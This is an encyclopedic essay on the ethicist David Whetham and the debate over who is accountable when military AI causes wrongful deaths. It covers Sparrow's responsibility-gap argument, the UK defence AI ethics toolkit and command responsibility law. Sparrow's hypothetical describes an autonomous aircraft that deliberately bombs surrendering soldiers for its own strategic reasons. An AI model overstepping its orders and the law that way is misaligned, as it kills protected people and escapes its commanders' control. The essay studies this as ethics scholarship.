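# David Whetham on responsibility and accountability for harm done with military AI

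## Whetham's work and the argument that nobody is responsible

David Whetham is Professor of Ethics and the Military Profession at King's College London and director of its Centre for Military Ethics. He works on the ethics of war and on how armed forces teach it. Since 2021 he has advised the UK Ministry of Defence on artificial intelligence.

Armed forces use AI to sort intelligence and to recommend targets, and some weapons can now steer their own attack. When such a system helps to kill somebody it should not have killed, Whetham argues that commanders and users must answer for the death, as they would with any other military capability. Some philosophers argue instead that a machine can cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap. In the best-known version of the argument, armed forces must therefore not use such machines at all.

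Whetham has spent most of his working life teaching officers. According to his King's College London staff profile, *David Whetham*, he delivers or coordinates the ethics teaching for between two and three thousand British and international officers a year at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. He also came to AI with some practical experience of accountability. In 2020 the Australian Defence Force appointed him to help its inquiry into allegations of war crimes by special forces in Afghanistan, and his review of leadership and ethics in Special Operations Command became an annex to the inquiry's report. In September 2025 he told an evidence session of the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence that he had just taken over as academic director at the Royal College of Defence Studies (APPG AI, *AI in Military and Defence*, 2025).

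Whetham advises the Ministry of Defence through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. He attended the meeting on 1 March 2021 at which the panel went through a draft set of ethical principles, though the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) attribute no remark to him. According to the minutes, the Oxford philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo warned that the draft should not conflate responsibility and accountability, and another member, Darrell Jaya-Ratnam, said Defence already had a clear tradition of distinguishing them. The draft's Accountability principle is called Responsibility in the published policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and requires clear human responsibility for every AI-enabled system. The policy also lists a "responsibility gap" among the challenges the ministry has to manage.

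It is hard to say how much of this is Whetham's doing. King's College London's *King's academic advises government on the ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits him with helping to develop the principles, and quotes him calling them "a good foundation from which to build", with much still to do to put them into practice. But the panel only advises, and it had met three times when the policy came out. It had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons, so Whetham's membership is no evidence that he shaped the British position on those weapons.

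### The toolkit and its authorship

The most detailed treatment of responsibility to come out of Whetham's work with the Ministry of Defence is an online training tool. In spring 2024 the ministry's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), invited bids to build it. A King's team led by Whetham and an outside partner, Compass Ethics, won the contract, according to the ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* for that September. The tool was modelled on the Military Ethics playing cards, which Whetham had developed earlier to get soldiers talking about ethical problems. The cards have since been translated into twelve languages and made into an app.

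The team used the same method for the new tool and carried out hundreds of interviews with stakeholders, according to its home page, King's College London's *UK MOD AI Ethics Principles*. The research showed that many of the scientists and engineers who build military AI had never formally studied ethics, and that some knew little about the values of the organisations they were building for, so the cards are written for developers. They are arranged on a picture of a tree, with ethical theory in the roots, the ministry's principles in the trunk, questions about applying them in the leaves, and case studies as the fruit. Whetham showed the panel a nearly finished version in February 2025, and the website was to follow once the tool had been cleared, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) for that meeting. By September, he told the parliamentarians,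 the officials who oversee responsible AI in each defence organisation had started using it as well.

Because of that history, the cards are limited evidence of Whetham's own views, and it would be a mistake to quote a sentence from one as his. The cards are unsigned. He led the team, but Compass Ethics and Dstl were also involved in the project, the text went through official clearance, and a disclaimer presents it as a way to start discussion within project teams. He has shown the tool to the panel and recommended it in Parliament, so he presumably agrees with its general position.

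The parliamentary evidence is a better source for Whetham's own words, since he said he was speaking "in a personal capacity". He argued that existing legal and policy frameworks are more adaptable than many people allow. He compared AI to a military dog, as the toolkit also does, to argue that using AI neither puts the decision to deploy a capability beyond criticism nor excuses the people handling it. A printed answer from the question session is blunter: "The chain of accountability remains with commanders and users." But APPG AI calls its document a transcript and summary, so the exact wording of the answers deserves less weight than the prepared statement.

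### Responsibility, accountability and command responsibility

The toolkit his team built defines responsibility and accountability narrowly. King's College London's card *Responsibility vs Accountability, what is the difference?* defines responsibility as the tasks and duties that a person or group must carry out, which several people can share. Accountability means being answerable for how those tasks turn out, and it normally falls on one person. A project team shares the responsibility for finishing the project, while its manager is accountable for whether it succeeds. The card also cautions that a decision can be right on all the evidence available and still end terribly through bad luck. A court martial, which already knows the outcome, has to ask what the person knew or should have known at the time.

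When philosophers discuss responsibility, they usually mean moral responsibility, which is being a fit target for blame or praise. This is easily confused with accountability, and the confusion causes a good deal of trouble. An organisation can decide in advance who is accountable by appointing somebody, but the appointment does not make that person blameworthy.

Command responsibility is a legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Two treaties set out its main elements. Article 87 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to require their commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol by the forces under them and, where necessary, to suppress and report such breaches. Commanders must also make sure that their troops know the rules. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach,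 or have committed one, must take steps to stop it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

Article 86 attaches liability to failure. A subordinate's breach does not clear the superior if two things are true:

- the superior knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude in the circumstances, that the subordinate was committing or was going to commit the breach;
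- the superior did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, makes this a rule of individual criminal liability. Under Article 28, a military commander is liable for crimes within the Court's jurisdiction committed by forces under the commander's effective command or authority, and effective control, if the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly. The prosecution must also show that the commander knew or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit such crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to refer the matter to the competent authorities. "Should have known" appears to reach further than the 1977 wording, since it can cover a commander who never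 had the information but ought to have looked for it. The prosecution must prove more against civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

Both treaties assume a human subordinate who breaks the law. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated, fits that assumption badly because a machine cannot form criminal intent. A commander who orders an unlawful attack with such a weapon is still liable for the order. If the order was lawful but the weapon did something else, the doctrine applies only by analogy. Holding the commander responsible may also be unfair. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, a West Point commentary on the US Defense Department's AI principles, points out that commanders are judged by the same standards when AI is involved,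 and calls it unrealistic to expect every commander to understand how the systems work.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) pressed that question of fairness much harder. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI does this deliberately, not because of a targeting error or confused orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers who saw it. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

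Sparrow's argument rests on a condition for fighting justly: for any death in war, and above all for civilian deaths, there must be someone we can justly hold responsible, morally and legally. One of his reasons is respect. He writes that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody need answer for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who decided on the death and why. He also argues that armies cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who committed them, and that the rule that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants makes little sense unless some person is answerable for following it. Sparrow accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents. His condition concerns weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines already violate it.

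Sparrow then argues that when an agent acts autonomously, its actions come from itself and reflect its own ends, and to that extent nobody else can be morally responsible for them. He is concerned with later machines that learn from experience and revise their own aims. He does not claim that the weapons of 2007 were like this, and in his view cruise missiles and other "fire and forget" weapons raised no new problem. He considers each candidate for blame in turn.

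The first people we might blame are the programmers, and we can if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. A more autonomous machine can also make more choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

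The commander is a much better candidate for responsibility. Sparrow concedes that an officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible for the deaths if they do. The same rule would cover a robot if it were merely unpredictable, but Sparrow thinks autonomy is more than unpredictability, because these weapons are supposed to choose their own targets. Orders influence that choice but don't determine it. He argues that as the weapons become more autonomous, the risk of punishing officers for decisions they didn't control grows, and at some point it stops being fair to hold them responsible.

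The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but we could hold it morally responsible only if we could punish it. On the accounts of punishment Sparrow finds most plausible, the offender must suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse, so destroying a robot would not be enough. A machine that could suffer like this would be a moral person, and its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's. That would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight in place of people.

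Sparrow compares this situation to the use of child soldiers. A child with a rifle is autonomous enough that the officer who gave the order does not fully control what happens, but the child understands too little to bear the blame. Sparrow expects advanced weapons to stay in that middle region for the foreseeable future. An army can still hold the commanding officer responsible for them, which he calls the only possible solution, but this wrongs the officer, and not doing so wrongs the dead. He concludes that using the weapon is unethical either way.

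Whetham also doubts that giving a human the final say would solve the problem for long. Battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link, so armies will be under pressure to let the machine decide. And a pilot who fires because an AI display has marked an aircraft as hostile is relying on a judgement that someone or something else made.

Sparrow's argument depends most on the step about the commander, which is also the least finished. He never says at what point control runs out, and he admits that the sense in which the machine "could" attack a different target remains somewhat mysterious. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept his condition but think he missed a way to meet it. A person of high standing could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the machine does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Consent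 would remove some of the unfairness to the officer, but it is harder to see how it would make the officer blameworthy for a choice that the machine made.

Sparrow's example is also very different from the weapons that have killed people so far. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, guided by AI trained to find fuel canisters and outside their operators' control. One miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three civilians who were running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. It looks more like the stray artillery shell than like the bombing of the surrendering column. By Sparrow's own reasoning somebody is to blame, because people chose what the drones would target and launched them. Moffett thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target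 was itself probably a war crime.

Andreas Matthias made an earlier version of the argument, with weaker assumptions about the machine, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He held that a machine that keeps learning in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it well enough to deserve the blame. Unlike Sparrow, he did not think we could refuse to use such machines, and he left the gap for moral practice and the law to deal with.

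No known text by Whetham names Sparrow, though his writing is scattered and one may exist. His team's toolkit discusses the problem on the King's College London card *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, but the card doesn't name Sparrow either. It draws instead on *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* by Deane-Peter Baker, who wrote a study of the ethics of special operations with Whetham and Roger Herbert. In his evidence to the parliamentarians, Whetham was answering a related claim, that developers will have to take the blame because nobody can court-martial an AI. Like Whetham, Sparrow would not blame careful developers, but he objects to holding the commander responsible, while Whetham wants the commander to remain accountable.

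## Why Whetham's toolkit denies that machines create an accountability gap

Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold commanders responsible for choices they did not control. The toolkit that Whetham's team built contains a reply that starts from a definition of control. The card *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 definition, under which A controls B if A can put B into whichever of its normal states A wants. So a person who controls a device must intend it to behave in some way and be able to make it behave that way.

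Baker's *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* adds knowledge to the conditions for control. If a device has an unlabelled off switch, a user who doesn't know what the switch does can't control the device, but a colleague who knows can. Control therefore depends on the user as much as on the engineering, and an army can lose control of a well-built weapon by giving it to people who don't know how to use it.

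Control doesn't have to be complete. An operator's sudden illness doesn't show that they never had control, provided such interruptions are neither routine nor expected. But some control is too slight to count. Someone who can steer a device left or right with an unmarked dial, but can't set how far it turns, has only "bare control", in the card's term. The toolkit has no rule for distinguishing bare control from meaningful control, and autonomous weapons may well fall near the boundary. An operator might choose when to launch one and which valley it will search, but be unable to tell which vehicle there it will attack.

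In the toolkit, accountability depends on foresight. Someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away before it lands is still responsible for the broken glass, because anybody could have predicted it. People are also accountable for what they should have known through proper checks, and not intending the harm is no defence. Putting a machine between the person and the harm changes none of this, so according to the card it does not "create an accountability gap".

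The argument holds for any harm that people could have foreseen. But the stone-thrower is responsible only because the broken window was predictable, and the card itself makes predictability a condition. The argument gives no reason to hold anyone responsible for harm that nobody could have predicted, so it does not support a general denial of a gap. Matthias worried that learning machines would make such harm more common, in which case more deaths could fall outside the foresight rule even if the rule stayed the same.

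### The dog and its handler

The toolkit's main illustration, which comes from Baker, is a dog. A dog makes its own decisions, and its owner may not be able to stop it in time, but the owner still answers for the harm if it attacks somebody. Baker thinks science fiction has given people an unhelpful picture of autonomous weapons. *The Robot Dogs of War* (Baker, 2021) instead compares them with mercenaries and military working dogs, as does Baker's book.

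On its card about the accountability gap, King's College London asks developers to imagine looking after a dog for a new neighbour, who has left a note about what it eats and when. If the dog bites someone, the sitter is accountable because they were in charge. The neighbour shares the accountability if the note left out something important, such as the dog's dislike of postmen. The note corresponds to a weapon's training manual, and developers have to ask whether any manual is enough or whether operators need hands-on instruction.

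The length of the dog's lead represents how much freedom a system has. A weapon confined to a fixed area is like a dog in a walled yard. Where there is no wall, the handler can keep the dog on a short lead, or allow a longer one and shorten it when the situation changes. The trainer and even the breeder may also have to answer for an attack if they contributed to it, but the handler remains responsible. The authorities may destroy the dog afterwards to protect the public, not to punish it.

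The comparison does weaken one step in Sparrow's argument, the inference from a machine's autonomy to the innocence of everybody else. A dog has its own ends and chooses whom to bite, yet few people think this excuses the owner. Sparrow suggests that people treat partly autonomous agents, by stipulation, as having either no autonomy or full autonomy, and he thinks the case of children shows that this doesn't always convince. He could reply that holding dog owners accountable might be another convenient stipulation.

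Dogs are also a poor guide to new machines in one respect, because what a handler ought to foresee depends on experience. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know roughly what a frightened one will do, but nobody has that sort of experience with a new targeting system.

### Which loop, and how much control

Many people would rather avoid these difficulties by keeping a human "in the loop". The card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?* shows that the phrase is ambiguous, using the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if that means the decision to launch, but not if it means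 the guidance to the target.

The same weapon can therefore fit opposite descriptions, and a promise to keep humans in the loop means little until somebody defines the loop. According to the card, US defence policy contains that promise only once, for nuclear weapons. The toolkit also extends human control beyond the moment of firing to political decisions, research, testing and deployment. This helps with accountability because it identifies more people who made choices, but it doesn't establish which of them should answer for a particular death.

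The card *What is the difference between "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human control"?* defines control as meaningful if the system behaves predictably and people can understand how it reaches its decisions and override it when necessary. Appropriate control varies with the risk, the importance of the decision and the system's reliability, so a system with a good record may need less supervision. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, reports that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now similarly writes of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". He thinks some states probably found the word "meaningful" too political.

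If meaningful control always requires the power to override, it is doubtful that anyone meaningfully controls a thrown stone or an AMRAAM, a missile that takes over after release. The idea of appropriate control avoids this problem by letting somebody decide that less supervision is enough. Much then depends on that decision and on the evidence that the weapon is reliable, which may come from tests in places very different from the battlefield. But the idea suits Whetham's position, because the person who made the decision can be asked to defend it.

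### One accident, three causes

Suppose an army sends an autonomous weapon to destroy tanks in a farming valley. The weapon, an example from Wood, recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from heavy farm machinery. It attacks a tractor and kills the family riding on it.

In one version, the army launched the weapon during the day in harvest week. Anyone who had checked would have known there would be tractors in the fields. Under the toolkit, whoever launched the weapon is accountable because the change in the surroundings was predictable.

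Suppose instead that the operator's training never covered farm machinery. As in the case of the neighbour's dog, the operator was in charge and is accountable, but shares that accountability with the people who left something so important out of the training. One might hold those people mostly accountable, since by Baker's test an operator who didn't know the weapon's limits had little control over it. Either way, somebody should have known better, so there is no accountability gap.

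In the last version, everyone does their job. The operator understands the weapon, the army checks that the valley is empty, and the launch takes place at night, when no farmer would be working. Then an earthquake strikes a town over the hill, and families flee across the fields on their tractors. The cards differ here. According to the card on meaningful control, if a well-trained police dog acts out of character after an unexpected change in its environment, the handler has not necessarily done anything wrong. But according to the card on the accountability gap, the owner or handler is accountable even if the animal "goes rogue", and "there are no circumstances in which there is an issue with accountability".

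The toolkit's definitions make these two statements compatible, since a person can have to answer for an outcome without being at fault. A commander might have to explain the deaths to an inquiry and to the family's relatives, and then show that nobody could have prevented them. But the card about control doesn't quite draw this distinction. It calls the handler "entirely responsible and accountable" where there was neglect or a predictable change, and leaves open what a blameless handler owes. The other card rules out any problem with accountability, but then includes a question about how developers can "mitigate the responsibility gap" and lists emergent behaviour among the difficulties. Perhaps the team meant the practical risk that nobody has been put in charge, which an organisation can fix by appointing someone.

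Holding a commander accountable without fault would give Sparrow part of what he wants, because the commander can explain the death to the relatives. But Sparrow also wants someone we can *justly* blame, and the toolkit offers only someone who is accountable. This substitution is harmless if accountability means having to explain, put things right and perhaps pay compensation. If it means punishing the blameless commander, Sparrow's charge of unfairness stands.

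Sparrow's condition allows for the occasional accident, so the earthquake is not a strong case for him either. Whetham would have to show that careful armies can keep such cases rare, and he can't show that by analogy with dogs.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

One way to make the blameless commander's position fairer is to ask for consent. Mariarosaria Taddeo, of the ministry's ethics panel, and Alexander Blanchard made such a proposal in 2022, which Chomanski (2023) describes and then criticises in *A Moral Bind?*. People who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted. If they go ahead, they take a "moral gambit", accepting moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does. Unlike Champagne and Tonkens, who tie this acceptance to high office, Taddeo and Blanchard want people to accept responsibility as individuals. They also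 want those people to understand the system properly, and they call for audits and ways to put mistakes right.

Whetham could use the gambit to explain why a commander should answer for an unforeseeable death, but Taddeo and Blanchard restrict it to non-lethal weapons. An officer can stake their own reputation on a machine, but using a lethal weapon also risks the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

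Chomanski objects that armed forces rarely make anyone face consequences. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, two other adults and seven children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an Islamic State attack, then in September admitted a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violations of law, and in December the defence secretary accepted the advice of two senior commanders to punish nobody. Chomanski also cites Amnesty International's finding that in the US military justice system commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even where their own judgement may be in question. In such a system, an officer who accepted responsibility for a robot might never have to do anything about it.

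This is a serious problem for Whetham too, because his position depends on the chain of command working. But people chose the target in Kabul, so the case is not evidence that autonomy creates the gap. It fits better with the claim in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice".

Chomanski also warns that if armies did enforce accountability, officers might become too cautious, because people would blame them for a robot's mistakes but not for lives lost while they waited. He compares them with officials at the US Food and Drug Administration. One supervisor agreed that the evidence for a new form of insulin was compelling but wouldn't approve it after only four months, because a quick approval would look bad if something went wrong. Chomanski concedes that soldiers may tolerate more risk than drug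 regulators. His worry also applies only where using the weapon would save lives; in other cases, some reluctance to launch it would be welcome.

### Sharing responsibility and limiting the machine

In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the Australian philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) denies that there is a moral responsibility gap, though he allows that there may be a legal one. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm that results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility.

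He gives the example of a drone strike on a man planting a bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is jointly responsible for the killing, so none can escape responsibility by blaming the others. Armed forces can also write new duties into a role, and whoever takes the role then has a moral obligation to carry them out. This gives some moral weight to the toolkit's repeated requirement that an accountable person be appointed. A commander who doesn't bother to check a weapon's limits when that is part of the job deserves blame for neglecting a duty, not just for holding the post.

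Miller's argument works well against Sparrow's own example. If an army knows that its aircraft may pick targets for reasons nobody anticipated, and sends it out regardless, the army's leaders have taken a known risk with other people's lives. We can blame them for that decision even though they didn't choose to bomb the surrendering soldiers. The argument works less well when the risk was small and the commander took every sensible precaution. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, a journal article from later the same year, Miller (2025) separates being responsible from being blameworthy. He can therefore call the careful commander responsible, but that doesn't supply the blame that Sparrow was looking for. He is also more cautious in this article, saying that "arguably" no moral gap exists.

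Miller only partly supports the case for fully autonomous weapons. He rejects lethal weapons that nobody can override, but he would accept some that fire by themselves while a human can still intervene, for example on a ship under attack from a large group of aircraft, with no civilians nearby.

Wood goes further and defends weapons that nobody can stop after launch. He argues that people can exercise meaningful control beforehand by deciding where the weapon may go, how long it may operate, what it carries and what it may attack. A weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away. An army that knows its anti-tank weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers can keep it away from building sites or use it only at night. If users understand the weapon and set its limits competently, Wood argues, it extends their will, much as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls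 the grenade even though civilians may turn out to be inside.

Of these replies, Wood's fits the toolkit best, because it explains how an army can still control a weapon on a long lead. It also explains why the army in the harvest case is at fault. In the earthquake case, it shows only that the army controlled its weapon, not that anyone is to blame for the deaths. Wood himself distinguishes controlling a tool from controlling outcomes.

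Wood's defence also leaves out the machines that worried Sparrow and Matthias most. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and he rules out weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could no longer rely on the limits they had set. Miller would consider a learning weapon if it couldn't learn during a mission. If Whetham's side adopts Wood's argument, it can deny that today's limited weapons create a gap, but it has to agree with Sparrow that armies should not use some of the machines Sparrow had in mind.

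## Who answers when a commander acts on an AI system's advice

Limits like Wood's, on where a weapon may go and what it may attack, are less help with a decision-support system, because this software only recommends targets or courses of action to a human who decides. A commander approves each strike and is the obvious person to hold accountable, but may be relying on an analysis that nobody in the headquarters can check.

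Whetham's team works through such a case in *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, part of the toolkit it built. An armed force wants a system to process battlefield data and recommend tactical and strategic decisions. It would take over the work of several staff officers, so the forward headquarters could be smaller and easier to supply and protect. The developers then imagine a failure in which a commander with little time launches a strike on the system's recommendation, but the data about civilian movements are flawed. The strike kills civilians and fails to achieve its military objective.

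The developers are responsible for the system's accuracy. They must test it thoroughly on representative data, and if they don't, they may be ethically "and perhaps legally liable" for mistakes they could have prevented. They must also design it to show the weaknesses in its data, explain its recommendations and offer alternatives. A warning about the civilian data might have led the commander to look for more intelligence. The organisation that deploys the system has to train its operators, write guidelines and encourage people to question what it recommends. The commander makes the decision and must remain "ultimately accountable". The case study lists needing fewer staff as a benefit, though one of the officers no longer needed might have noticed that the civilian data looked wrong.

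The case study also calls accountability "a shared responsibility", which is confusing because, under the toolkit's own definitions, people share tasks but one person normally answers for the outcome. The most sensible reading is that developers, trainers and commanders all had duties, and that the commander has to answer for the decision to strike. This fits the wording, which makes commanders accountable "for their actions"; these need not include every mistake in the software. If the screen showed that the civilian data were twelve hours old and the commander attacked anyway, the commander is at fault. If the screen showed nothing and the commander had asked about the data and received a false assurance, the commander still has to explain the strike, but most of the blame belongs to others.

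Philosophers call it moral luck when we judge people differently because of things outside their control. Two commanders might receive the same recommendation, make the same checks and approve the same kind of strike, but one hits an empty building and the other hits a building where a family took shelter an hour earlier. Probably only the second will face an investigation. In its card on responsibility and accountability, King's College London calls the difference between a medal and a court martial "wafer thin", and adds that a commander can also bungle a decision and get away with it. A fair court therefore has to reconstruct what the commander's screen showed and what further checks there was time to make.

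Software can make its recommendations easier to trace by logging the information it used and the options it rejected. Lukas Filler makes this point in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, but he distinguishes traceability from accountability. Even if a log shows how a recommendation came about, a person must still answer for acting on it.

### Giving every risk an owner

An inquiry into the deaths would be simpler if the Ministry of Defence had decided beforehand who was responsible for each part of the system, as its Responsibility principle requires. According to the toolkit's card *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, every element of a system needs somebody who owns its risks from development to decommissioning, including elements from outside suppliers. The ministry has to decide again who owns each risk if it moves the system to a new setting. In the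 command case, one person might own the risk that the civilian data are out of date, and another the risk that commanders misunderstand the system's confidence scores.

Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable AI*, is the ministry's policy on developing and using AI responsibly, and requires an ethical risk assessment. Its second part is a Dstl toolkit for carrying out that assessment, with a library of example systems, a primer of five questions and question sheets on each of the ministry's principles. The developers in the command case start with these before they explore their best and worst cases. Somebody with authority still has to accept any risk the assessment identifies.

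Under the principle, the designated duty holder should also refuse responsibility and accountability for a system unless satisfied that they can exercise enough control for the risks involved. This is a better reply to Sparrow than the comparison with dogs, because nobody has to answer for something they can't control. But it probably helps the person who accepts the system into service more than the commander who has to use it. An officer in a headquarters under attack may find that the system is already running, that the staff officers it replaced have gone, and that refusing its advice would endanger their own troops.

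### Drones and the Afghanistan Inquiry

Whetham wrote about the accountability of institutions well before he worked on AI. His articles on drones are about remotely piloted aircraft, not AI, and his 2020 review for Australia's Afghanistan Inquiry is about soldiers suspected of murdering prisoners and civilians.

In *Killer Drones* (2013), Whetham discussed the public debate over accountability and the legitimacy of military force when new technologies are involved. In *Targeted Killing* (2015), he responded to the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, who had proposed a Drone Accountability Regime to help make states comply with existing law when they kill with drones. Buchanan and Keohane worried that states would violate other countries' sovereignty, use force too readily because drones carried less political risk, and target civilian leaders. Whetham called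 the proposal "both welcome and timely". He also pointed out that states can carry out targeted killings with missiles, helicopters, snipers or special forces, and suggested that much of the public anger about drones was really about targeted killing. On AI, he similarly directs attention to the people who decide to use a capability.

His Australian review goes much further into how an institution fails. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) by the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force disclosed allegations of 39 unlawful killings, none of them in the heat of battle. Whetham had to explain why soldiers knowingly committed murder and why apparently nobody reported it, and to determine whether senior commanders could or should have known.

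Whetham doubted that a few "bad apples" could be the whole explanation. Soldiers resented a policy under which the force soon released many of their captives, and some planted weapons or radios on detainees so that it would hold them longer. He suggests that they later did the same to justify killings. Junior officers often waited in an overwatch position until their men had secured a compound, so they didn't see what happened inside. Legal officers helped to write reports that made it look as if the soldiers were following the rules, and in some cases the reports kept wrongdoing from scrutiny. Officers also dismissed complaints from the Red Cross and local elders as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation.

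Whetham expected only a tiny minority to be held legally accountable, but he also wanted "wider organisational accountability" for the system that had made the failures possible. In King's College London's *Professor David Whetham appointed by the Australian Defence Force* (2020), he repeated that accountability had to extend beyond the people directly implicated. His later statement to the parliamentarians placed accountability for AI more narrowly, with "commanders and users". If he applied the Australian standard to the command case, the officials who bought the AI system and cut the staff would also be accountable.

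These findings about commanders are the Inquiry's, not Whetham's. The Inquiry found no credible information that troop, squadron or task group commanders had known of the crimes or failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or discover them. It still held that they bore "moral command responsibility and accountability" for what happened under their command, and recommended a review of their decorations. It explained that the task group's commanding officers bore this responsibility because of what had happened on their watch, not because of personal fault. It exempted the higher headquarters, which had too little command and control over the task group.

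So an army can hold commanders accountable without finding them at fault, and can use a lesser sanction than prison. Losing a medal still damages an officer's reputation, and the Inquiry accepted that each case would need a fair procedure. But these officers may not have been blameless. Whetham reported that many people had described widespread knowledge of the wrongdoing, which made it "very difficult to believe" that simple disinterest explained the lack of oversight. If that is right, at least some people in the chain of command should have asked more questions, and the example is not purely one of accountability without fault.

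### Can a commander fairly answer for a system they can't inspect?

The officers in Afghanistan could have walked into the compound or questioned a witness, but a commander can't question a neural network in the same way. In 2026 an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, described a hypothetical case. At 2.47 in the morning, a partner country's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. A partner's intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, has spent sixteen hours building a picture of the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer has thirty to advise. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, gets an answer and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, but the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

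The article objects that Australia has published no standard for judging this commander, who must exercise command responsibility for recommendations they "neither built nor reviewed, and cannot fully audit". Its author doesn't conclude that the commander should be excused, and suggests procedures units could try. An operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any warning about its data, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second officer would have to approve the riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask whether evidence independent of the AI showed that the target was lawful. This last check is probably the most useful for accountability, because it gives the commander something they can reasonably answer for without understanding the model.

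The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, thinks the commander will often be blameless. His example is the 2016 match in which AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in ten thousand times. Commentators thought the move was strange or bad, but later analysis suggested that it had won the game. Simpson expects military systems to make similarly surprising recommendations, such as sending a tank into streets where an officer would normally send infantry, and he thinks much of the systems' value will come from such recommendations.

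A commander can't judge such a plan by the usual principles, because it conflicts with them. They can only go by the system's general reliability, and the people who bought the system and approved it for use were mainly responsible for establishing that. Simpson concludes that a commander who follows the guidance on using the system is not to blame if its advice turns out badly. He applies this to unsurprising recommendations too, and accepts that the commander would deserve no praise for a success either. Responsibility moves to the people and institutions that authorise and regulate the system. Nobody may deserve blame if the expected benefits justified the risk to innocent people.

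Simpson also shows how a human in the loop can become a scapegoat. He imagines a ship's gun that must hit a thousand incoming targets in five seconds but fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator approves every shot without judging any of them. An armed force that blamed the operator for a mistake would be exploiting them to protect itself.

His argument is convincing for the gun and for some battle plans, but less so for the toolkit's case. A commander may be unable to tell why a program recommends putting a tank on a particular street, yet still be able to ask how old the civilian data are or send a drone to look at the building. Following the instructions isn't enough of an excuse if there was time for such checks. If there wasn't, the commander has a better defence, and somebody else has to explain why the force fielded a system that allowed so little time.

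Chris Jenks, the law professor who wrote the Lieber Institute commentary, focuses on what a commander could foresee. He imagines a crewed aircraft and an AI-enabled one under the same commander, each of which mistakes a school for an enemy command post. People might accept the pilot's error as reasonable, and Jenks asks why they should treat the machine's differently. A commander who learns of both errors and sends both aircraft out again may be criminally liable. But it is hard to say what a commander should foresee from a weapon that learns new targets while it circles, especially since the enemy may be trying to deceive it. Before the commander received the system, other people had also decided how much risk it should take.

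Jenks therefore considers an idea that Geoff Corn called procurement accountability. Under it, testers would be criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon might mistake a school for a command post and didn't do what they could to address it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the mistake, nobody would be criminally liable the first time it happened, as with some human mistakes. Jenks thinks people who find this unacceptable need to explain why.

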